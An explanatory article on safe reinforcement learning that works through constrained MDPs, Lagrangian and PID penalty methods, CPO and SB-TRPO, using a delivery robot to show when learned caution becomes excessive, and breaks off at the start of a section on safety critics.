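# Safe reinforcement learning under constraints, and the problem of permanent conservatism

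## Safety constraints in reinforcement learning, and when caution is excessive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The action also moves the environment into a new state, usually with some randomness. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward, $J(\pi)$, and most formulations count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

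A reinforcement learning agent has to discover which actions lead to reward by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. This is harmless in a video game, but a physical robot can break itself or whatever is next to it. Safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The definition therefore includes methods that make the agent safe only once it is deployed, even if it takes dangerous actions while learning.

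### Costs, budgets and the constrained problem

One way to discourage harm is to subtract points for it. The designer then has to guess an exchange rate between, say, minutes saved and falls, and a bad guess produces either a reckless robot or one that never leaves its dock. The usual alternative keeps harm in a separate number, the cost, and has the designer set a budget, which is the most cost the designer allows. This turns the MDP into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the model to Eitan Altman's 1999 book, whose publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In safe reinforcement learning one objective stays an objective and the others become limits:

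$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_C(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost, summed the same way $J(\pi)$ sums rewards, and $d$ is the budget. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route that ices over in winter or a long route that stays clear. It earns a reward of 10 per trip on the short route and 6 on the long one. On the short route, it falls on 30% of winter trips and 1% of summer trips. It never falls on the long route. The owner allows an average of at most 0.05 falls per trip. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction $q$ of its winter trips, it averages $0.3q$ falls and a reward of $6 + 4q$ per trip. The limit caps $q$ at $0.05/0.3 = 1/6$, so the best winter policy takes the short route on one trip in six and earns an average of 6.67. In summer, the short route causes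 only 0.01 falls per trip, so the best policy always takes it and earns 10.

Solutions to CMDPs often randomise, like a robot that rolls a die at a fork. In an ordinary MDP, some policy that never randomises is always as good as any other, but this can fail once a constraint is added. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which randomising beats every fixed choice, and shows that banning randomisation can reduce the reward by as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ constraints an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states, so a robot with one budget needs to randomise at no more than one fork.

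The practical objection to randomising is harder to answer. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that it is hard to get people to accept randomised decisions where someone has to explain and account for each one, such as in autonomous driving. If the owner forbids randomising and the robot cannot count trips and take the short route every sixth time, it will take the long route all winter.

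### What the limit applies to

The budget above limits average cost. Researchers also use limits on the probability of failure and limits that apply at every step, and the choice changes which policy counts as best. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, describes seven formulations, most of them variations on these.

A limit on average cost is the most popular safety constraint, largely because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward and the same tools work on both. It is also the loosest, because it allows a terrible trip as long as enough uneventful ones keep the average within the limit. This is why *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a soft statistical statement".

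A limit on the probability of failure restricts how likely the agent is to do anything unsafe during an episode, regardless of how many times it does so. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem as maximising expected reward, subject to a probability of at least $1-p$ that the whole run satisfies a safety rule. If the robot can fall at most once per trip, this limit is the same as the average-cost limit on a single trip, but the two differ over longer periods. Twenty short trips in summer, each with a 1% chance of a fall, produce 0.2 falls on average but an 18% chance of at least one fall.

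Probability limits are hard to optimise directly. A common workaround is to limit the expected number of unsafe events instead, since the probability of any unsafe event cannot exceed that number. Wachi and colleagues class this as a conservative approximation, because every policy that meets the substitute limit also meets the original, but some policies that meet the original limit fail the substitute. Suppose the owner capped the chance of any fall over a summer at 20%. The original limit would permit 22 short trips, but the substitute would permit only 20. The gap is small here because falls are rare, and it grows as they become more common.

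The strictest constraint is a limit on every step, which requires the cost of each action to stay under a threshold with probability one. It is meant for systems where limiting the average cost is not enough. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had in mind data-centre cooling units and robots, where some constraints "must never be violated". Kushwaha and colleagues add the altitude corridor of a drone and the torque limit on a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can irreversibly damage the hardware.

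For the delivery robot, a rule of "never fall" excludes a 1% risk just as it excludes a 30% risk. The robot must take the long route all year and earn 6, which is the best any policy can do under that rule. An observer who sees a robot taking the long route in July therefore can't tell whether it is too cautious without knowing which limit its owner set.

Shields, which block unsafe actions as the agent proposes them, usually test each action on its own. A shield with one fixed threshold can enforce a local condition, but *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* points out that it cannot express a budget for total cost over an episode. To enforce such a budget, a controller has to track the cost so far, and be more permissive while the total is low and stricter as it nears the limit.

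### Safety during training and safety afterwards

Any of these limits can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy the agent uses during training, which is far more demanding. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, observed that much recent work produced a safe policy after training, but that safety during training was still an open problem. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, state that it is typically impossible to guarantee that an agent built on deep neural networks never runs a policy that violates the constraint while it learns. They therefore count violations separately for the whole of training and for the final policy.

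Safety guarantees depend heavily on the kind of limit. In their 2024 table of representative algorithms, Wachi and colleagues list 18 that learn by live interaction under an average-cost limit. They mark 12 of these as having no safety guarantee, five as having one only after convergence, and one as having guarantees both during training and after convergence. Of the eight algorithms for a fixed limit at every step, seven have both guarantees. An algorithm without a guarantee may still be safe in practice, but nobody has proved a bound on how often it will break the limit during training.

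Methods that guarantee safety during training often depend on something the agent has before it starts. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) assumes that the agent already knows one strictly safe policy and its expected cost, because without one it is difficult to stay within the constraint early in learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume data from earlier runs or from a simulator. For the delivery robot, the long route is a safe starting policy. Starting there is sensible, but the policy is poor, and the robot still has to find a better one.

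### The price of the constraint and over-conservatism

A constrained agent usually earns less than an unconstrained one, and complaints about this often run together two losses that deserve separate treatment. Write $\pi_0$ for the best policy that ignores the budget, $\pi^*$ for the best policy that obeys it, and $\pi$ for the policy that the agent actually follows. Then

$$J(\pi_0) - J(\pi) = \big[J(\pi_0) - J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big]$$

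The first bracket is the reward that even the best policy must give up to satisfy the constraint. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes in passing that an optimal solution to the safe problem may earn less than unconstrained learning. No algorithm can remove this loss, and reducing it would require a looser budget. For a policy that obeys the budget, the second bracket is over-conservatism, the reward lost because the agent avoids more than it needs to. Better training can remove that loss, at least in principle.

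For a robot that always takes the long route, the split looks like this (reward per trip):

| | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy ignoring the budget | 10 | 10 |
| Best policy within the budget | 6.67 | 10 |
| Always the long route | 6 | 6 |
| Price of the constraint | 3.33 | 0 |
| Over-conservatism | 0.67 | 4 |

In winter, the constraint accounts for most of the reward the robot loses, so its caution is close to right. In summer, the robot could satisfy the constraint without losing any reward, so the whole loss of 4 is due to over-conservatism. Under the stricter rule of "never fall", the constraint would account for that same loss of 4, and the robot would not be over-conservative at all.

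Outside toy problems, nobody knows how much reward the best policy that meets the constraints would get, so researchers use proxies, such as how much of the cost budget an agent leaves unused. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) rates a solution more highly the higher its reward and the closer its cost to the desired budget. The reasoning is that an agent well under budget could probably get more reward. This holds in winter, when the always-long robot never falls but could get more reward by using its allowance of 0.05 falls per trip. It fails in summer, when the best policy averages only 0.01 falls per trip and would gain nothing by using the rest of the allowance.

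Hitting the budget does not show that an agent is performing well either, because another agent can evidently earn more reward with about the same harm. The same paper reports that its method earned 30% more reward than CPO, an established method, on one simulated navigation task, although both came about equally close to the budget.

Better evidence comes from cases where a good safe policy is known to exist. Mani and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid island where stepping into the water ends the episode with a penalty and only the goal square gives a reward. The agent learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point until the episode timed out. It avoided the water but did not reliably reach the goal. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's input, the same learning method found the optimal policy. A safe route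 to the goal therefore existed, and the first agent did not have to give up the reward to avoid the water. This is a toy problem that uses a penalty rather than a budget, and the extra input was privileged information. The result shows that over-conservatism can be severe, but it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

### Changing conditions and permanent conservatism

An environment is non-stationary when its dynamics, rewards or hazards change over time, as the icy route does between January and July. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* that safe reinforcement learning methods generally assume a fixed environment. Their example of a changing one is a Mars rover that meets unfamiliar terrain and shifting weather while its own parts wear out. They formalise the problem as a non-stationary CMDP,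 in which the transition probabilities, rewards, costs and budgets may all differ from one task to the next. The agent must maximise reward on its current task while staying within the cost limits of that task and every earlier one, since old conditions can return.

Some over-conservatism is temporary. An agent that knows little about a hazard keeps its distance, gathers data and then moves closer. In the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, agents recovered strong reward as the number of samples grew. Permanent conservatism is over-conservatism that does not shrink with further experience, or that outlasts the danger that caused it. The agent on the island meets the first condition, because within its training run it explored less as the episodes went on. The delivery robot meets the second if it learns in winter to avoid the short route and still avoids it in July.

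"Permanent conservatism" is a label for this persistent case, not an established term in the field. Researchers mostly write about "overly conservative" policies or shields, usually without saying whether the problem would go away with time. They also write about static shields. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the typical shield as a "static observer" and build one that updates as data arrives. They warn that a shield that starts out too conservative may, in the extreme, prevent the exploration that would correct it. Even their adaptive shield assumes that the environment does not change.

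A policy that was optimal when learned can become over-conservative when conditions change. Suppose the robot learned the exact winter optimum, one short trip in six, and kept following it in summer. It would still earn 6.67, but that is now 3.33 below the best policy that stays within the limit on falls. An owner who monitors only falls would see an excellent record, because the robot never exceeds the limit. The reverse mistake is much easier to notice, because a robot that follows its summer policy in winter falls on 30% of its trips, six times the limit.

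The caution should stay in one case between those two errors, when the robot cannot tell the seasons apart and the budget must hold in each of them. One short trip in six is then the best it can do all year. The constraint therefore requires it to give up 3.33 on each summer trip until it has a way to tell the seasons apart, such as a thermometer.

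## Training against a cost budget

Lagrangian methods subtract a penalty for harm from the reward and adjust the size of the penalty during training, so the designer does not have to guess it. Constrained Policy Optimization, an established alternative, keeps the reward unchanged and restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays within the budget.

### A learned price for harm

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into a search for a policy and a price:

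$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, the inner maximisation is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each unit of cost subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward, so any standard algorithm applies. The outer minimisation searches for the right value of $\lambda$.

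Training alternates between the two. The agent first improves its policy at the current price. It then measures how much cost the policy incurs and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate. The penalty weight rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when the agent stays under it. The maximum keeps the weight from going negative, because a negative weight would reward the agent for causing harm.

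In winter, the delivery robot's short route is worth $10 - 0.3\lambda$ per trip after the penalty, and the long route is worth 6. The two are equal at $\lambda = 4/0.3 \approx 13.33$. The robot does best by always taking the short route when $\lambda$ is below this value and always taking the long route when $\lambda$ is above it.

A fixed penalty can fail badly if it is too low or too high. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred enormous costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A learned penalty can adjust in either direction during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it can fall again once the policy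 is "safely conservative", which makes a learned penalty a possible remedy for permanent conservatism.

Deep reinforcement learning versions add little to this method. *SGPC* (2026) describes a common arrangement with two critics, neural networks that estimate the future reward and the future cost of an action. The policy update favours actions with a high estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times the estimated cost, and the update to $\lambda$ follows. Adding these steps to PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a general-purpose algorithm, gives PPO-Lagrangian, and many other algorithms can be adapted in the same way.

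### The zero duality gap

There may be no Lagrange multiplier that leads to the best policy within the budget. For each multiplier, the inner maximisation gives an upper bound on the reward that policy can earn, because the policy would score its full reward plus a credit for any unused budget. The outer minimisation finds the lowest of these bounds. If the lowest bound is above the true optimum, the difference is a duality gap, and solving the min-max problem does not solve the original one. Non-convex problems like this one often have such a gap.

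Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that here the gap is zero. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and costs and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. The robot meets both, since the long route causes no falls and the budget allows 0.05. Its bound at price $\lambda$ in winter is

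$$\max(10 - 0.3\lambda,\; 6) + 0.05\lambda$$

This equals 10 when the penalty per fall is 0 and 7.5 when it is 30. It reaches its minimum at a penalty of 13.33, where it equals 6.67, which is exactly what the best winter policy earns.

The proof relies on randomising, which ensures that for any two policies there is a third whose expected reward and cost are weighted averages of theirs. The curve of best reward against allowed cost is therefore concave, so it has no dips that a fixed penalty per unit of cost would miss. If the owner forbids randomising, the best winter reward drops to 6 but the lowest bound stays at 6.67, leaving a gap of 0.67.

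Even with no duality gap, knowing the optimal $\lambda$ is not enough to determine the optimal policy. At $\lambda = 13.33$ both routes score the same, so the robot has no reason to choose the optimal mix, which takes the short route on one trip in six. Suppose that the robot always switches to whichever route is better at the current $\lambda$, and that $\eta = 0.1$. An update in which it takes only the short route raises $\lambda$ by 0.025, and one in which it takes only the long route lowers $\lambda$ by 0.005, so it takes the short route in about one update in six. Its average over many updates is optimal, but during each short-route update it falls on 30% of its trips.

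The guarantee weakens further for neural networks, which can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on each step's reward relative to the one before. At $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies $\epsilon$ by 100. They also acknowledge that most networks in the literature cannot approximate arbitrary policies, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. For example, a robot that picks its steering angle this way cannot take the left fork on some trips and the right fork on others without sometimes steering into whatever is between them.

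The convergence proof also makes the demanding assumption that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy at every penalty weight. The analysed algorithm completes a full round of policy training before each weight update, whereas practical versions update the policy and the weight together to save computation. An experiment compared the two approaches in a small grid world with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe one. When an exact planner found the best route at each weight, the gap effectively vanished. When a single policy update replaced the planner, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. Both agents learned to use the safe bridge. With a very coarse policy, which treated many neighbouring squares as one, the agent could not learn a successful route.

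None of this limits the cost of the policies that the agent runs during training.

### Lag, overshoot and PID control

The multiplier $\lambda$ depends on the whole history of costs, so it reacts late. While the agent is over budget, $\lambda$ keeps climbing, even if the agent has already started to improve. It peaks only when the cost comes back down to the limit. By then $\lambda$ is too high, which makes the agent too cautious, and it falls only slowly. The agent therefore oscillates between exceeding its budget and being too conservative.

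In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this pattern from control engineering. The standard update to the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the penalty, is integral control, which responds to accumulated past error. When an integral controller is badly tuned, its response typically lags the error by a quarter-cycle. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments they tried from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which makes the problem worse because many policies may break the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

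Lag in the learned penalty can also cause agents to exceed their cost limit well into training. In Achiam and colleagues' running task, a Lagrangian agent stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. It then needed a larger penalty to contain its costs, but the learned penalty rose too slowly and costs spiked.

Raising the learning rate of the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ shortens the lag but can reduce the reward. Stooke and colleagues found that a high learning rate removed the oscillations in one four-legged-robot task but also lowered the agent's long-run return, which they attribute to $\lambda$ swinging between extremes. They divide the whole training objective by $1 + \lambda$ to keep update sizes stable, so when $\lambda$ is 30, the reward term has a weight of only 1/31 and the agent learns little about how to do its task.

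Their remedy is PID control, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It sets the price to

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta = J_C(\pi) - d$ is the current excess over the budget, $I$ is the running total of past excesses (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. The proportional term raises the penalty weight as soon as the agent exceeds its budget and removes that increase as soon as the agent is back within budget. The derivative term responds to rising costs before they reach the limit. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the standard method.

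In four Safety Gym environments, adding the proportional term reduced total violation during training across a wide range of integral strengths. It also kept returns high in the environment where the researchers examined the trade-off most closely. The scale of the rewards caused a separate problem. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged but raise the break-even price to 133.3, so the same learning rate would take ten times as long to reach it. The researchers therefore scaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, which made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

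Later results for PID control are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a standard Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the PID agent had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that also estimates and cancels outside disturbances, and shows that PID and the standard Lagrangian method are special cases of this controller. It reports less oscillation, though only in simulation.

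### How long the robot keeps to the long route

Suppose the price has overshot to 30 by the end of winter and the robot now takes only the long route. With $\eta = 0.1$ and no falls, each update lowers the price by $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$. The robot's data show that the short route caused a fall on 30% of trips, so it will not try that route again until the price drops below 13.33. That takes $(30 - 13.33)/0.005$, or about 3,333 updates, which is a little over two days at one update a minute or about nine years at one a day.

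The price can rise five times as fast as it drops, because the robot exceeds its budget by 0.25 falls per trip on the short route in winter but can never be more than 0.05 under it on the long route. The price can drop by at most $\eta d$ per update, so a tighter budget also makes the agent slower to recover. With a budget of 0.005 falls per trip, the same wait would last about 33,333 updates.

A high initial Lagrange multiplier has a similar effect. A designer might choose one to keep the agent safe early on, expecting it to fall later. If the multiplier started at 1,000, the robot would need about 197,000 updates before it tried the short route. Achiam and colleagues used that initial value on their two simplest tasks. The agents satisfied the constraint, but their return could be substantially lower as a result. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, documentation for a library of safe reinforcement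 learning algorithms, warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and that small values can lead to constraint violations.

PID control would hardly shorten the robot's wait once the Lagrange multiplier was high, because most of the multiplier would come from the integral term, which falls at the same rate as before. With $K_P = 1$, the proportional term lowers the multiplier by only 0.05, and the robot retries the short route about ten updates sooner. PID control would help mainly if it kept the multiplier from reaching 30.

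The robot avoids the short route in summer because it still believes it falls on 30% of short trips. At the true summer risk of 1%, a penalty of 30 per fall leaves the short route worth $10 - 0.01 \times 30 = 9.7$, well above the long route's 6. The penalty would have to exceed 400 to make the long route better. If the robot still made an occasional short trip, it could learn the new risk and switch long before the penalty had fallen to 13.33. The falling penalty matters most when the robot has stopped collecting evidence, because it eventually makes the short route worth trying even under the old belief.

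A Lagrangian agent can therefore recover from excessive caution, provided its policy can still change. If the owner stops training after winter, the penalty no longer has any effect. An algorithm that learns only from the actions it takes also needs some continued exploration. If the probability of choosing the short route has shrunk to almost nothing, lowering the penalty does not by itself produce new short trips to learn from.

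When the budget is zero, the Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because costs cannot be negative and the agent can never be under budget. An agent that has become too conservative therefore cannot recover through a falling multiplier. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) argues that this makes Lagrangian methods with a zero limit very sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, and that a large starting value causes persistent over-conservatism. The zero-duality-gap theorem does not cover this case because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget.

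### How reward falls as the budget tightens

Tightening the budget affects the robot's reward very differently in winter and summer. In winter, the best reward is $6 + 13.33d$ for any budget $d$ up to 0.3, so each 0.01 cut from the budget reduces the reward by 0.13. The slope, 13.33, is the break-even price. In summer, the owner can cut the budget from 0.05 to 0.01 without reducing the reward, because the short route causes only 0.01 falls per trip. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0 then reduces the reward by 4.

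In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured curves like these on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They trained agents at 25 fixed values of the Lagrange multiplier between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds, and plotted return against cost at the end of training. The study used 2,480 training runs, including comparisons with learned multipliers. Because each point comes from a trained agent, better policies might exist above the curves.

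The curves differed between tasks, and their steepness varied within a task. Tightening the limit reduces reward only slightly where a curve is flat, but a lot where it is steep. In a comparison of standard and PID price updates at two cost limits per task, the better method depended on the limit. A benchmark that tests each task at a single limit can therefore give a misleading ranking, and much of the literature comes close to this by using the customary Safety Gym limit of 25.

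Lagrangian methods have done much worse with a cost limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tested them at zero instead of 25 and found that they could not earn a reasonable reward, which it attributes to unstable training. Kanwar and colleagues suggest that agents need to incur some cost to learn, and that the amount varies by task. They estimate it at around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on a task where the robot pushes a box, and well below 1 on tasks that limit a robot's speed. If so, a zero limit not only lowers the best achievable reward but also rules out many of the policies that an agent would pass through on its way there.

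### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is designed to keep every policy during training close to the budget. It estimates how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then makes the change that it predicts will increase reward the most while keeping cost within the budget.

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy network and $\theta_k$ for their current values. CPO replaces the full problem with a local approximation:

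$$\max_{\theta}\; g^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^\top H (\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of reward and cost, and $c$ is the current cost minus the budget. The last condition defines a trust region, which limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can move from the old ones, as measured by the KL divergence, which the matrix $H$ approximates. The limit matters because CPO predicts a new policy's reward and cost from data that the old policy collected. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent extension of CPO, notes that these predictions match the true values and slopes at the current policy. They become less reliable further away.

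At each iteration, CPO runs the current policy, estimates these quantities and solves the local problem. It then shortens the proposed step, if necessary, until it satisfies the limits on the sampled data. If the agent is so far over budget that no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint, CPO instead takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

CPO also uses Lagrange multipliers to solve the local problem, but it computes them from scratch at each update, so it has no accumulated multiplier that must decay after a bad winter. Suppose the robot still takes one short trip in six when summer arrives, and its data now show the 1% risk. With $\delta = 0.01$ and accurate estimates, CPO could raise the share of short trips above 95% in about 14 updates. A Lagrangian robot that was still making those trips could also respond quickly, since a multiplier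 of 13.33 is far too low to deter it at the summer risk. If either robot had stopped taking the short route altogether, it would have no data showing that the ice had gone.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far one CPO update can overshoot the budget:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$\epsilon_C$ is the largest change, over all states, in expected future cost when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. The bound assumes that CPO solves its trust-region problem exactly, and even then it is loose at ordinary settings. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which Kanwar and colleagues used for CPO, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If the agent can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon_C$ is above about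 0.07.

Because of these approximations, Achiam and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin. They trained a model to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, and added that predicted chance to the agent's actual cost. This improved compliance with the real limit. The margin deliberately makes the agent more cautious, and an overly pessimistic model would make the agent give up reward unnecessarily.

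In the original experiments with simulated point robots, four-legged robots and humanoids, CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every task, while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. Later comparisons have not consistently favoured CPO. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms performed as well as CPO or better in the Safety Gym benchmark by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. Achiam co-wrote both the CPO paper and the benchmark, so a preference for a rival method is unlikely to explain the different results.

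### SB-TRPO and budgets of zero

With a budget of zero, CPO can get stuck. According to Kanwar and colleagues, its recovery steps reduce cost but often lead to a policy that barely attempts the task. Once the cost reaches zero, CPO must keep it there, so it cannot reach a better policy if every route to one passes through policies with some cost.

Their alternative, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), asks for less progress on safety at each step. Let $c^*$ be the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. SB-TRPO looks for the highest reward subject to

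$$J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_{\text{old}}) - c^*\big)$$

The parameter $\beta$, set to 0.75 in the paper, is the fraction of the available cost reduction that each update must achieve. Setting it to 1 gives CPO with a zero budget, including CPO's recovery steps. Any lower value leaves some freedom to increase reward while the cost is still falling.

In practice, the algorithm computes the step that most improves reward and the step that most reduces cost, then blends them. Suppose the cost step would lower cost by 4 and the reward step would raise it by 2. At $\beta = 0.75$ the update must lower cost by 3, so the cost step gets a weight of 5/6 and the reward step gets 1/6. The change in cost is then $-4 \times 5/6 + 2 \times 1/6 = -3$.

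This fraction is guaranteed only within the local approximation. The paper proves that a small enough step in the blended direction reduces the real cost whenever the cost gradient is not zero. The step also does not reduce reward, as long as the cost-reducing step does not itself work against reward. Both results assume exact gradients, but in practice the algorithm estimates them from samples.

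Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with 11 other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost limit of zero. They trained each algorithm for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives final results on four of the tasks. Each cell shows average reward, average cost and the percentage of episodes without a violation. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization) is the unconstrained method from which CPO takes its trust region.

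| | Point Goal | Point Button | Car Circle | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | 1.9 / 15 / 47% | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% | 860 / 0.0003 / 100% |
| CPO | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% | −3.2 / 5.8 / 76% | 0.96 / 0.98 / 99% | 880 / 0 / 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 / 42 / 47% | 3.2 / 76 / 18% | 8.7 / 22 / 86% | 890 / 2.9 / 58% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 / 17 / 79% | −0.72 / 15 / 62% | 13 / 18 / 81% | 160 / 2.1 / 60% |
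| PPO with PID control | −2.3 / 17 / 81% | −1.8 / 24 / 59% | 1.3 / 27 / 91% | 1000 / 0.08 / 84% |

The clearest evidence of over-conservatism comes from Car Circle, a task in which a car earns reward for circling while it stays inside a boundary. CPO and SB-TRPO each completed 99% of episodes without a violation, but SB-TRPO earned almost eight times as much reward at a lower average cost. The constraint therefore cannot explain most of the gap in reward. CPO did just as well as SB-TRPO on Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot must keep to a speed limit, so the problem depends on the task.

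The results on the other two tasks are harder to interpret. In Point Goal, SB-TRPO earned more reward than CPO, but its cost was twice as high, so it may have earned part of the difference by taking more risks. CPO's negative score is still a bad sign, because a robot that stood still would score about zero and presumably hit nothing. The reward depends partly on moving towards the goal, so the total can turn negative if the robot moves far enough away.

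On the five hardest of the eight tasks, SB-TRPO's average cost was between 8 and 18, and between 21% and 53% of its episodes included a violation. Kanwar and colleagues motivate their work with settings where any cost means catastrophic failure, such as a robot colliding with a person. Every algorithm failed by that standard on these five tasks, and Kanwar and colleagues say that SB-TRPO is not ready for direct use in safety-critical systems.

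SB-TRPO also seems better at avoiding excessive caution than at escaping it. Its idealised update never allows the cost to rise, so if it started from a zero-cost policy that barely attempted the task, it, like CPO, could not pass through higher-cost policies to reach a better one. Its advantage is that it approaches zero cost more gradually and can learn the task on the way. The update directions on Car Circle support this explanation. SB-TRPO's were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from the direction of steepest reward improvement, while CPO's were mostly around 90 degrees or more and so improved reward little or not at all.

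The comparison is less controlled because SB-TRPO ran without critics, estimating reward and cost directly from complete episodes, while the other algorithms kept theirs. When Kanwar and colleagues added critics to SB-TRPO, its reward on Point Button rose from 1.9 to 5.0, but its cost rose from 15 to 36. They think the reward critic learned well from frequent feedback, while the cost critic had only rare and delayed violations to learn from, and that this pushed the policy towards riskier behaviour. Removing critics from CPO had no clear effect, so the lack of critics does not explain the whole difference between CPO and SB-TRPO.

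## Learned estimates of danger

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure, or how much future cost it will bring. An agent can use these estimates to train its policy and to reject actions that look too dangerous before taking them. Rejecting these actions offers some protection during training, when the policy is still poor. But the critic has to learn from failures, which the agent is trying to avoid, and an agent that rejects an action collects no new evidence about it.

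### How a safety critic learns from failures

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, in *Recovery RL*, use a critic that learns from recorded steps. Each record includes a label $C(s)$, which is 1 if the state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. The critic's estimate $Q$ should satisfy a Bellman equation, which defines the danger of an action now in terms of the danger one step later:

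$$Q(s,a) = C(s) + (1-C(s))\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

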